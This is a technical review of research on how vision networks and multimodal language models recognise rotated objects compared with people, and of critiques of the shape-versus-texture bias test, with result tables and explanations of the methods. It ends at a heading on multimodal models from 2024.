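Five vision networks took the same test, and each network's answer was whichever of the two labels it scored higher. Six multimodal language models received the picture with a written question that listed the two options. SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, matches pictures with text but does not write answers, so the label closest to the picture counted as its answer.

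| Accuracy (%), guessing gives 50 | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100 | 79.7 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
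| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

Rotation had no measurable effect on people who could take their time, but it lowered the vision networks' scores by more than 30 points. The multimodal models performed anywhere from chance to human level.

The test used only 96 rotated pictures, so each one changes a score by about one percentage point. GPT-4o and SigLIP are effectively tied, and Gemini 1.5 Flash made about two mistakes, too few to rank it against people. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the experimenters counted any answer outside the two options as wrong. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe their successors.

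### How fair was the comparison?

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because a neural network, EfficientNet-L2, had mislabelled them, and the wrong option was the label it had given. This could make other networks look worse than they are. Ollikka and colleagues left EfficientNet-L2 out of the comparison and checked the rotated pictures it had labelled correctly separately from those it had mislabelled. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on the first group and 54.2% on the second. People with unlimited time scored close to 100% on both.

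The human advantage therefore remains, but it shrinks from about 32 points to about 20. A random sample of poses would probably give a figure in between. Ollikka and colleagues give 14.5% as EfficientNet-L2's failure rate on random poses, though Abbas and Deny reported that number as a drop in accuracy. If the rate is roughly right, using it to weight the two groups puts the vision networks at about 76% instead of 67%.

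The missing backgrounds are a smaller concern. They make the pictures unrealistic, but they also ensure that a canoe can't be recognised from the river around it. Each object appeared both upright and rotated in the same empty setting, so rotation must have caused the difference in accuracy. To check whether the artificial look of the renderings was causing errors, Ollikka and colleagues tested the five networks on objects turned by up to 10 degrees from upright. The networks scored between 91.1% and 100%. Plain backgrounds probably did not handicap the strongest networks either, because the best ones in Abbas and Deny's tests did better on grey backgrounds.

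The two-choice format may have helped people more than the vision networks. A person who can't recognize a rotated stretcher may look again after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick", and see that only one fits. A vision network scores all 1,000 classes in one pass and cannot process the picture again with the two options in mind. The human score of 98.9% measures how well people choose between two labels, and they would surely do worse at naming the objects unaided.

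### Explaining Gemini's score

Multimodal language models also receive the labels together with the picture, and Ollikka and colleagues suggest that this may let them fit the labels to the picture as people do. But being able to do this isn't enough for a high score, since all six models could and the two Claude models did no better than the vision networks. It also isn't necessary for a fairly good score, since SigLIP matched GPT-4o although it only measures how close a picture is to each label.

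Training data is another possible explanation. Gemini may have been trained on more pictures, or on more pictures of rotated objects. Abbas and Deny's results make this plausible, since models trained on more data usually recognized unusual poses better.

Gemini's training data may also have included these particular objects. All 51 came from Sketchfab, a public website for viewing three-dimensional models. The experimenters made the rotated pictures themselves, so Gemini could not have memorised those, but familiarity with the objects might have helped. Google published too little about Gemini's training for outsiders to decide between these explanations. A test with newly designed objects would at least show whether familiarity mattered.

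Rewording the question made a modest difference. On the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled, a different wording lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%. Swapping the order of the two labels made no difference.

### What people do with the extra time

People who saw a rotated object for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the vision networks. With 150 milliseconds, their accuracy rose by almost 19 points on rotated objects and 8 on upright ones. The further gain with unlimited time is harder to interpret, because the participants had already seen the pictures once, had the labels in front of them and saw no flickering squares afterwards.

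This fits older findings in psychology. In 1985 Pierre Jolicoeur reported that the time people need to name a drawing of an everyday object increases linearly with its angle from upright. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had found the same pattern in 1971 for people judging whether two shapes were the same. Response times would increase by a constant amount per degree if people rotated the object in their minds at a steady speed. An ordinary vision network, by contrast, performs the same number of steps for every picture.

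Ollikka and colleagues list several things the brain might do with the extra time. It may collect more evidence, since coarse and fine detail reach the visual areas at different times and the signals are noisy. Feedback from later visual areas to earlier ones may also help. Earlier research suggests that this feedback starts after about 80 milliseconds, so the flickering squares may have cut it off for people who saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds. The visual areas may also exchange signals with other brain regions, including those that direct the eyes from one part of the object to another. These exchanges probably begin only after 150 milliseconds, so they can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150.

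The experiment does not distinguish between evidence collection and feedback, which may be parts of one process. Ollikka and colleagues consider feedback a promising addition to artificial networks. Gemini's result does not show whether feedback is necessary, because nobody outside Google knows how Gemini arrived at its answers.

Viewing time also matters to the claim that models have caught up with people on distorted pictures, since Geirhos and colleagues limited it to 200 milliseconds. But time alone doesn't explain why the conclusion about poses was different, because people already led the vision networks by 21 points after 150 milliseconds.

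### Similar accuracy, different errors

At 40 milliseconds, people scored 69.8% on rotated objects and the vision networks 67.1%, but their errors fell on different pictures. The similar scores therefore don't show that a network is a good model of a person's first glance. The networks did 26 points worse on the pictures that EfficientNet-L2 had mislabelled than on the rest, while people at 40 milliseconds did about equally well on both groups. Error consistency, which measures shared errors after correcting for accuracy, was also significantly higher between two networks than between a network and a person.

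The design of the test contributes to both results. Pictures selected because they fool one network will tend to fool similar networks too. Guessing also lowers error consistency, because guesses are unrelated to anyone else's errors. If people either recognise the object or guess, a score of 69.8% means they recognised about 40% of the objects and guessed the rest. The results show clearly that one network's mistakes carry over to other networks much more than to people. They are weaker evidence that people use a different method at first glance.

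Individual pictures suggest what the difference might be. The networks labelled the stretcher a "matchstick", perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people got it right even when shown it for only 40 milliseconds. People often mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour, while the networks could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people rely on an object's overall structure and networks on its details, but acknowledge that a proper test would need to vary the texture of three-dimensional objects separately from their structure.

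Many of the pictures that people found hard at 40 milliseconds showed an object, such as a corkscrew or a violin, with its long axis pointing at the viewer. Others didn't show a part that helps identify the object, such as the face of a watch. Both problems are common after a quarter turn, so people and networks may share some causes of difficulty even though they fail on different pictures.

### Training on difficult viewpoints

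The most direct fix is to train models on unusual views. Abbas and Deny point out that this is harder than adding noise or blur, because no simple operation on a photograph can show parts of an object that the camera didn't capture, such as the underside of a bus.

A network trained on images of cars from above, but of buses only from the side, would have to transfer what it learned about the overhead view to recognise a bus from above. Madan and colleagues studied such unseen combinations of category and viewpoint in CNNs in 2022. Ollikka and colleagues cite their work among several studies that found much lower accuracy on unusual poses, so developers can't count on this transfer.

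Several methods search for the viewpoints that harm recognition most. ViewFool (2022) tests networks with adversarial viewpoints, which are camera positions chosen because the network fails from them. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues used such viewpoints for training, an approach similar in principle to the worst-of-ten training that Engstrom and colleagues applied to two-dimensional images. Omniview-Tuning (2024) adapts the approach to models already trained on images and text, so that they need further training but not retraining from scratch.

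Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, report that Ruan and colleagues found both CNNs and transformers sensitive to viewpoint, and that adversarial training helped more than ordinary rotation of the training pictures. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, object that any training-time fix requires developers to decide in advance which changes to train for, that retraining a large model is expensive, and that classes with few training examples benefit less. They were promoting a rival method, but these objections seem fair.

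### Searching for the most typical view

Singhal and colleagues' method, FoCal, changes the image without altering the classifier. It produces many versions of the input, picks the one that looks most typical and passes it to the classifier, a process called canonicalisation.

For a rotated object, a program called TRELLIS first builds a three-dimensional model from the single picture and renders it from 60 directions. FoCal then gives every rendering an "energy", which is low for typical pictures:

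E = γ₁ × E_CLIP + γ₂ × E_diffusion, where E_CLIP = α × (mean class score) − β × (highest class score).

The class scores measure how closely CLIP's features for the picture match those for each class name, and α and β are adjustable weights. Suppose both weights are 1 and there are only three classes. A side view of a bus might score 0.30 for "bus" and 0.12 for each of "harp" and "shield", so the mean is 0.18 and E_CLIP is −0.12. A view from below might score 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 for the same classes, which gives a mean of 0.19 and an energy of −0.01. The side view has the lower, and therefore better, energy because it clearly resembles one class.

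The other term uses Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures by removing noise. The program adds random noise to a rendering and measures Stable Diffusion's error in predicting that noise. The error tends to be smaller for pictures that resemble its training images.

If every view of an object led to the same set of candidates, FoCal would always choose the same one, and the classifier's answer would not depend on the original pose. Rotations of a flat picture can meet this condition. In three dimensions it holds only approximately, because TRELLIS has to fill in the sides that the picture doesn't show. Even when the answer is stable, the classifier may misclassify the chosen view.

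On Objaverse, FoCal raised accuracy on the worst view of each object from 12.0% to 62.0%, with some loss on good views. But Singhal and colleagues defined the worst view as the one where the classifier gave the correct label the lowest probability, so almost any other view would do better. A single random rendering already gave 56.2%, and averaging the classifier's scores over ten random renderings gave 63.7%. Ranking views by energy helped average accuracy more, which was 79.5% for the lowest-energy view and 67.8% for a random rendering. Averaging over the ten lowest-energy views did best, with 84.5% overall and 71.3% on the worst views.

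The results for real objects have the same problem, because Singhal and colleagues selected CO3D frames for which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3 or below 0.5.

| Accuracy on difficult CO3D frames (%) | Below 0.3 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original frame | 5.7 | 28.5 |
| Frame rotated at random in the picture plane | 38.8 | 46.6 |
| Reconstructed object from one fixed direction | 45.9 | 53.4 |
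| Reconstructed object from the direction FoCal chose | 49.5 | 55.3 |

Rotating the frame at random produced about three quarters of FoCal's gain in the first column. The ranking step added only 2 to 4 points over using a fixed view of the reconstructed object.

Rotating pictures within the image plane is a cleaner test because the pictures were not selected for difficulty. The eight candidate rotations are 45 degrees apart.

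| ImageNet accuracy (%) | Upright | Randomly rotated | Upright, with FoCal | Randomly rotated, with FoCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 62.4 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 58.8 | 72.7 | 71.2 |
| CLIP | 77.1 | 67.0 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

FoCal removed nearly all the difference between upright and rotated pictures, but it sometimes turned an upright picture the wrong way. With CLIP, it helps more than it harms if more than roughly a fifth of the pictures are rotated. With ResNet-50, the threshold is about two fifths, far more than most photograph collections contain.

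Computation is the other cost. It grows as

N × (cost of making a version + cost of its energy + cost of classifying it),

where N is the number of versions. With 60 renderings and two large models to rank them, this is a great deal of work for one label. Singhal and colleagues suggest using the search only when a picture needs it, and in a preliminary test they could tell upright from rotated pictures with 95% accuracy. Somebody still has to decide whether to search over rotations, viewpoints or lighting, since FoCal does not choose the type of change itself.

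### Matching parts across viewpoints

Features that change little with viewpoint would reduce the need for such a search. Lilova and colleagues compared how much the features of seven vision transformers change with viewpoint, without training the models further. They used photographs of objects in 15 categories, including sofas, toilets and toy dragons, taken from camera angles up to 90 degrees apart.

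The program divides reference photographs into patches and stores each patch's features with its correct label, either "background" or one of the categories. For every patch in a photograph from a new angle, it finds the 30 most similar stored patches and combines their labels. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions. In the easy version, the program stores views at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees and is tested on the angles in between. In the extreme version, it stores only the view at 0 degrees.

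| Average overlap | Easy | Extreme | Extreme as a share of easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 96 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 95 |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 93 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 85 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 69 |

DINOv3 was best at every level of difficulty and lost little when it had only one reference angle. SigLIP2 did badly even with four reference angles, so its low score is mostly due to something other than a lack of them. Its features may describe a whole picture well without distinguishing the parts. TIPS, another model trained on pictures with text, was the only one whose score dropped by more than a tenth of its starting value from one angle to the next, which happened at 30 degrees.

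Lilova and colleagues suggest that DINO-style training, which rewards similar features for altered copies of one picture, makes features more stable across viewpoints. That is plausible, but the seven models also differ in their training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. The test is also easier than naming an overturned object, because the memory holds labelled examples from only 15 categories and the camera moves by at most a quarter turn.

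## Doubts about the shape–texture test, from 2022

The belief that people recognise objects by overall structure and networks by local detail comes in large part from tests in 2019 with cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. Since 2022 several groups have found faults in the pictures, the human experiment and the score, and have built other tests.

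### Textures with outlines in them

Burgert and colleagues object that style transfer copies colour and pieces of contour from the texture picture, when it was supposed to copy only the surface. One of their examples is a boat with the "texture" of chairs. A network that labels it "chair" may have recognised part of a chair rather than a texture.

Kim and colleagues looked for this leakage across the 16 categories. If style transfer separated the two cues cleanly, networks' accuracy by shape should be highest for the categories whose silhouettes and edge drawings they recognise best, and their accuracy by texture should be unrelated to either. Accuracy by shape correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy by texture was also somewhat correlated with the shape measures. These correlations are rough, since there are only 16 categories, but contours are plainly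 visible in some of the textures.

Style transfer also has no setting that makes the two cues equally easy to recognise. In one picture, the elephant skin hides the keyboard. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in these pictures, and the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. In the original study, people had recognised nearly all the texture pictures before style transfer, so style transfer probably made many of the textures hard to recognise.

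Networks show the opposite imbalance. ImageNet-trained CNNs, choosing among all 1,000 labels, named the texture in 21% of the pictures and the shape in 4%. One reason may be that Geirhos and colleagues used only textures that their four networks had classified correctly. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because the cues are unequal, but the same pictures favour shape for people and texture for networks, which is roughly what the 2019 paper claimed.

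### White backgrounds

Style transfer covers the whole picture with the texture, including the background. This gives texture an advantage in the many CNNs that average their evidence over all positions. In an early test of how much this matters, *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) laid a white mask over the background of the original conflict pictures, at six opacity levels from invisible to solid white.

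They also replaced the classification task with one modelled on experiments with children. Each trial used three pictures: an anchor, one with the same shape as the anchor, and one with the same texture. The program compared the network's internal features for the three and counted a choice for shape if the anchor was closer to the same-shape picture than to the same-texture one. Every trial therefore counted, unlike in the original test.

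With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose shape slightly more often than texture. The vision transformers, including CLIP, chose shape in 70 to 80% of trials, as did a CNN trained on video from a camera worn by a small child. A ResNet-50 trained without labels, using DINO, came close to 100%. The supervised networks showed a very similar pattern when Tartaglini and colleagues used the original classification method instead.

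An untrained ResNet-50 with random parameters also preferred shape quite strongly, which was suspicious. The anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so overlapping pixels alone could have made them similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore shrank the objects and moved them to random positions, and all the networks still chose shape more than half the time.

They then made 256 new pictures by filling 16 simple, unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures. The preference for shape was weaker here, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large. With the objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance and the trained one chose shape more often. So ImageNet training had made the network more sensitive to shape, even for unfamiliar shapes.

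Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, confirmed the effect of the background in 86 networks. Masking the background raised an adjusted version of shape bias about as much as training on stylized pictures did. Because the score changes this much when only the background changes, it is a poor measure of how well a network represents shape.

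A white background makes the outline stand out much more sharply than in most photographs, so it is not neutral either. People answered by shape even with the textured background. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating the object from its surroundings. If so, the original pictures did reveal a weakness, though not necessarily a preference for texture.

### Answers in the form of icons

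Tartaglini and colleagues' other explanation is that participants in the human experiment answered by clicking on one of 16 icons showing the outlines of objects. Someone who noticed both the cat and the elephant skin might have chosen the cat because its icon matched the outline in the picture. Burgert and colleagues raise the same objection, and used written category names in their own experiment.

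People still often answered by shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to answer by texture, but they used the same icons, which could have influenced these answers too. None of these critics repeated the original experiment with words instead of icons, which would be the simplest check. The icons probably don't explain all of people's preference for shape, since people also identified the shape far more often than the texture when asked to name both.

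### The ratio and the list of labels

Kim and colleagues point out that, because shape bias is a ratio, a network that answers by shape 8% of the time and by texture 2% of the time gets the same score, 80%, as one that does so 80% and 20% of the time. The first network hardly recognises anything in the pictures. The score can also rise because a network gets worse at recognising texture, without getting better at recognising shape. Hermann and colleagues had already seen something similar in a network trained to detect rotation.

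Kim and colleagues also object to the restricted list of labels. The original test considers only the ImageNet classes that belong to its 16 categories. Suppose a network's highest-scoring label for a cat-shaped picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". There is no rabbit category, so the test records "cat", and the network gets credit for the shape even though "cat" was only its second choice.

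The texture bias remains with all 1,000 labels. Of the 14 CNNs for which Kim and colleagues report both versions, 13 have a lower shape bias with the full list than with the restricted one. AlexNet's falls from 26% to 20% and VGG-16's from 11% to 10%. Restricting the list also makes sense because people had only 16 answers to choose from.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues object to putting shape and texture in conflict at all, because a network's preference between two cues doesn't show how much it depends on either one. They therefore removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

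- **Shape.** They cut the picture into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid was meant to destroy the global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid the local shape of the parts as well.
- **Texture.** They used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel mainly with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fine surface detail but mostly keeps strong edges.
- **Colour.** They converted the picture to greyscale.

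The researchers checked the filters by measuring how much texture and shape remained in 800 ImageNet photographs after filtering. The texture measure combines the variation among neighbouring pixels with the strength of the high frequencies. The shape measure compares the filtered photograph's edges and brightness gradients with those of the original.

| | Texture remaining (1 = original) | Shape remaining (1 = original) |
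|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Patches shuffled, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patches rotated in place, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

They chose the bilateral filter because it gave the best compromise between removing texture and keeping shape.

Twenty people and 12 networks then classified 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. Most were photographs that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and could answer "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5.

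| Share of original accuracy kept (%) | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

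The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that modern training greatly reduces this dependence. Architecture alone doesn't explain the results, since the same ResNet-50 design kept 62% without local shape after newer training, about as much as the vision transformer. But newer methods did not always help. An EfficientNet trained on 300 million extra images kept only 24%.

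The probability threshold made the networks look somewhat worse than they were. When the highest-scoring category counted as the answer, the standard ResNet-50 scored 36% without local shape, and ConvNeXtV2 scored 75%, close to the human figure.

Having only 16 broad categories probably helped the networks classify images without texture. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88% of the classes. Corn, zebra, spider's web, guacamole and stone wall were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

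### What does shuffling destroy?

These figures compare unequal losses of information. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling removed 82% of the shape, but the bilateral filter removed only 48% of the texture. The network might have lost much more accuracy if the filter had also removed 82% of the texture. This is hard to test because the filters that remove more texture also damage shape.

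The texture score of 1.00 for shuffled pictures is also limited evidence that the original textures are intact. Shuffling adds fine detail by creating new edges where patches meet, and the measure counts any value above 1 as 1. The score therefore shows only that shuffled pictures have at least as much fine detail as the originals.

Shuffling must damage any texture whose pattern is large compared with the patches. In a 224-pixel picture, the patches of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A 17-pixel-wide square window lies entirely inside one patch in about a third of its possible positions, since (37 − 17 + 1)² / 37² = 0.32. For a 33-pixel-wide window, the share is only about 2%, but it rises to about a third with a 3 × 3 grid.

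A network that relied only on surface patterns 33 pixels across would therefore do fairly well on the 3 × 3 grid and badly on the 6 × 6 grid, much like the standard ResNet-50. BagNets had shown that features this size are enough to label most ImageNet photographs. The ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy at 6 × 6 is therefore strong evidence that it needs intact regions wider than a few dozen pixels, but not strong evidence that it uses those regions for local shape instead of coarse texture.

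Burgert and colleagues ran a control for the new edges that shuffling creates. They shuffled a picture, copied only the two-pixel-wide strips along the patch borders, and laid these over the unshuffled original.

| Accuracy kept (%) | 2 × 2 grid | 4 × 4 grid | 8 × 8 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, borders only | 95 | 81 | 54 |
| Standard ResNet-50, shuffled | 92 | 55 | 7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, borders only | 99 | 96 | 91 |
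| ConvNeXtV2, shuffled | 98 | 86 | 35 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude, correctly, that the borders alone do not explain the loss. But with the 8 × 8 grid, thin lines over an otherwise untouched picture lowered the standard ResNet-50's score by 46 points, half as much as shuffling did. The same lines lowered ConvNeXtV2's score by only 9 points. Some of the improvement that they attribute to less reliance on local shape may therefore come from greater tolerance of unfamiliar lines.

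More generally, suppressing a cue can understate how much a network uses it, because the network loses little accuracy if another cue is sufficient by itself. CLIP kept at least 94% of its accuracy when global shape, texture or colour was suppressed, but this doesn't mean that it ignores all three.

Burgert and colleagues also removed two kinds of information at once from the images shown to networks pretrained on ImageNet and adapted to other photograph collections. The networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. This supports the paper's conclusion, though the test relies on the same filters.

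### Medical and satellite images

People are an obvious standard for which cues a network should use in photographs of everyday objects, but the useful cues may be different in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five collections of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, and suppressed the same three cues.

The collections have different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

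relative accuracy = (accuracy without the cue − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

With ten classes, for example, a fall from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which makes sense for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour to remove. Removing texture reduced performance moderately on tissue and blood-cell images and only slightly on retina and skin images.

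The satellite networks' performance fell much more than that of networks for ordinary photographs when texture was removed, and less when shape was removed. A field or residential area has no characteristic outline, so it is natural to recognise it by its surface pattern. Networks pretrained on ImageNet relied slightly more on shape for satellite images, and their drop in performance without texture or colour was up to 20% smaller.

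These results fit Geirhos and colleagues' explanation of texture bias, that networks learn whatever cues work on their training data. They also mean that training a network to prefer shape could make it worse at some tasks.

### The same patches, a different animal

Doshi and colleagues avoided filters. They made each pair of pictures from the same 16 square patches, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. Except where patches meet, the two pictures have exactly the same local content and differ only in how the patches are arranged.

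They used a model that generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the noise twice, once for the picture given the description "wolf" and once for a rearranged copy given the description "elephant". It then undoes the rearrangement in the second estimate and adds the two estimates together. Each step makes the picture look more like a wolf and its rearranged version more like an elephant.

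The collection has 72 pairs of pictures showing nine kinds of animal. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network labels both pictures correctly. A network that labels both pictures in a pair "wolf" when only one shows a wolf gets one right but scores zero for the pair. Random guessing would score (1/9)², or about 1.2%.

| | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
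|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| Vision transformer, trained on labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 61.1 |
| SigLIP | 75.0 | 77.8 |

The vision transformer and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but their scores on this task differ by 54 points. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The BagNets did little better than guessing, so features at the seams between patches do not seem to be enough to solve the task.

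The configural score ranks models differently from shape bias. Training on stylized pictures and adversarial training both raised shape bias considerably but hardly changed the configural score. Across all 86 models, the correlation between the two measures was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score correlated more strongly than shape bias with robustness to noise (0.81 against 0.62) and with a tendency to rely on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32).

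To find out how DINOv2 achieves its score, Doshi and colleagues limited which patches could exchange information in one layer at a time. The score fell sharply when each patch could use only those at most two patches away, especially in the middle layers, but hardly changed when it could use only more distant ones. Combining distant parts of the picture therefore seems essential to DINOv2's success. The transformer trained on labels depended much less on this long-range exchange.

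The pictures look like paintings, which may disadvantage ImageNet-trained networks compared with models trained on web pictures. But unfamiliar style probably isn't the main problem, because the networks trained on stylized pictures had practice with painted surfaces and still did badly. The best models approached the human score, but people chose their answers from icons here too, and the test covers only whole animals in one artistic style.

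### New cue pictures and a new score

Kim and colleagues designed their test, REFINED-BIAS, to fix all the faults they had listed. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, have a distinctive texture.

Each picture shows only one cue. To show shape, the program isolates the object, blurs its interior and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To show texture, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from the outline, and rearranges them. People then removed the pictures that turned out poorly.

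In a study with 88 participants, 66 people saw the new pictures and 22 saw the old conflict pictures. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures in the new pictures, compared with 78% and 42% in the old ones, so the two cues are much closer in difficulty in the new pictures.

The new score uses all 1,000 labels. If the correct label has rank r in the network's list, the picture scores 1/r. The average over N pictures is the mean reciprocal rank:

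sensitivity = (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N) / N.

For three pictures with the correct label in first, second and fourth place, this measure is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.58. Ordinary accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts only the first picture as correct. Kim and colleagues report shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately, and compute a shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two.

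| | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference (%) | Shape bias on the old pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 0.24 | 0.80 | 23 | 6 |
| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39 | 26 |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50 | 22 |
| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55 | 21 |
| ResNet-50, stylized and ordinary pictures | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59 | 37 |
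| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46 | 74 |

(The preferences follow from the two sensitivities.)

The last row shows why the old ratio can mislead. Adversarial training raised shape bias from 22% to 74% but made the network worse at recognising both shapes and textures. The newer training recipe greatly improved shape recognition but left shape bias almost unchanged.

No picture in REFINED-BIAS contains two cues, so it no longer measures what happens when cues conflict. It measures a network's shape sensitivity on clocks and hourglasses and its texture sensitivity on strawberries and cheetahs. ResNet-50's preference of 50% therefore means that it does about equally well on these two sets of pictures, and it could still choose texture whenever a photograph contained both cues. The pictures made of white lines on black also look very unlike photographs. Kim and colleagues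 reduced this problem by choosing distinctive classes, on which ImageNet-trained CNNs averaged 46% for shape and 63% for texture.

### The new tests against each other

Kim and colleagues also criticise the earlier alternatives. They say that Tartaglini and colleagues neglect local shape in their masked pictures, and that Burgert and colleagues do not fully account for low-level texture and still depend on ratios. The complaint about ratios is partly fair, because a fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% gives the same ratio as a fall from 50% to 40%. But Burgert and colleagues also report the original accuracy and give results for each cue separately, so readers can see the difference.

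Their main evidence is a comparison of 32 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training, including training on stylized pictures and on distorted textures, to increase the preference for shape, and adversarial training to leave it unchanged. Results from REFINED-BIAS matched all five expectations. Those from Burgert and colleagues' method did not, and even indicated a shift towards texture after training designed to encourage shape.

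This is unconvincing because the expectations are assumptions about what the training should do, and a test does well in the comparison by matching them. Two of the groups also contain only three networks each.

The preference score can still mislead in the way that Kim and colleagues criticise. The SimCLR network, which they expected to prefer shape, was only slightly more sensitive to shape than the ordinary ResNet-50 (0.59 against 0.56), but less sensitive to texture (0.43 against 0.57). Its preference for shape was higher mainly because it was less sensitive to texture. The separate sensitivities show this difference, so they are the more useful part of the method.

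### How much of the 2019 claim survives

Later work supports the original measurement. Kim and colleagues obtained the same 22% for ResNet-50 on the conflict pictures, and Tartaglini and colleagues found an even stronger preference for texture with a different procedure. Standard ImageNet-trained CNNs usually classify these pictures by texture, unlike people. The dispute is over whether we can infer much from this about how the networks classify ordinary photographs.

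Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape, and reserve "texture" for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail. Kim and colleagues call repeating patterns texture and all others shape. In the 2019 pictures, "texture" was whatever style transfer preserved, including pieces of contour. A flamingo's beak is local shape by both of the newer definitions, but style transfer could easily have carried it over as texture. Burgert and colleagues' finding that CNNs rely on local shape is therefore partly a new description of what Geirhos and colleagues had observed.

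The definitions make a practical difference for fine surface detail, such as fur. If CNNs needed this detail, smoothing should have harmed them badly, but with 16 categories the standard ResNet-50 lost only a fifth of its accuracy. This casts doubt on the stronger reading of the 2019 paper, that these networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture. There is now stronger evidence that they depend on some kind of local information, since ResNet-50 did badly both when patches were shuffled and when the same patches formed two different animals.

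Burgert and colleagues also reject the idea that CNNs have an inherent texture bias. Geirhos and colleagues had not claimed this, because they attributed the bias to the training data, but some defenders of the texture-bias claim now attribute it to the architecture of CNNs. That view is hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 results, because the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy on shuffled pictures with newer training as with standard training.

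Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer because it keeps pictures closer to ordinary photographs than line drawings are, and this reason also still has some merit. Shuffled patches, white backgrounds, painted animals and white contours on black are all unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, so a low score on any of them may be partly due to that unfamiliarity.

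## Multimodal language models, from 2024

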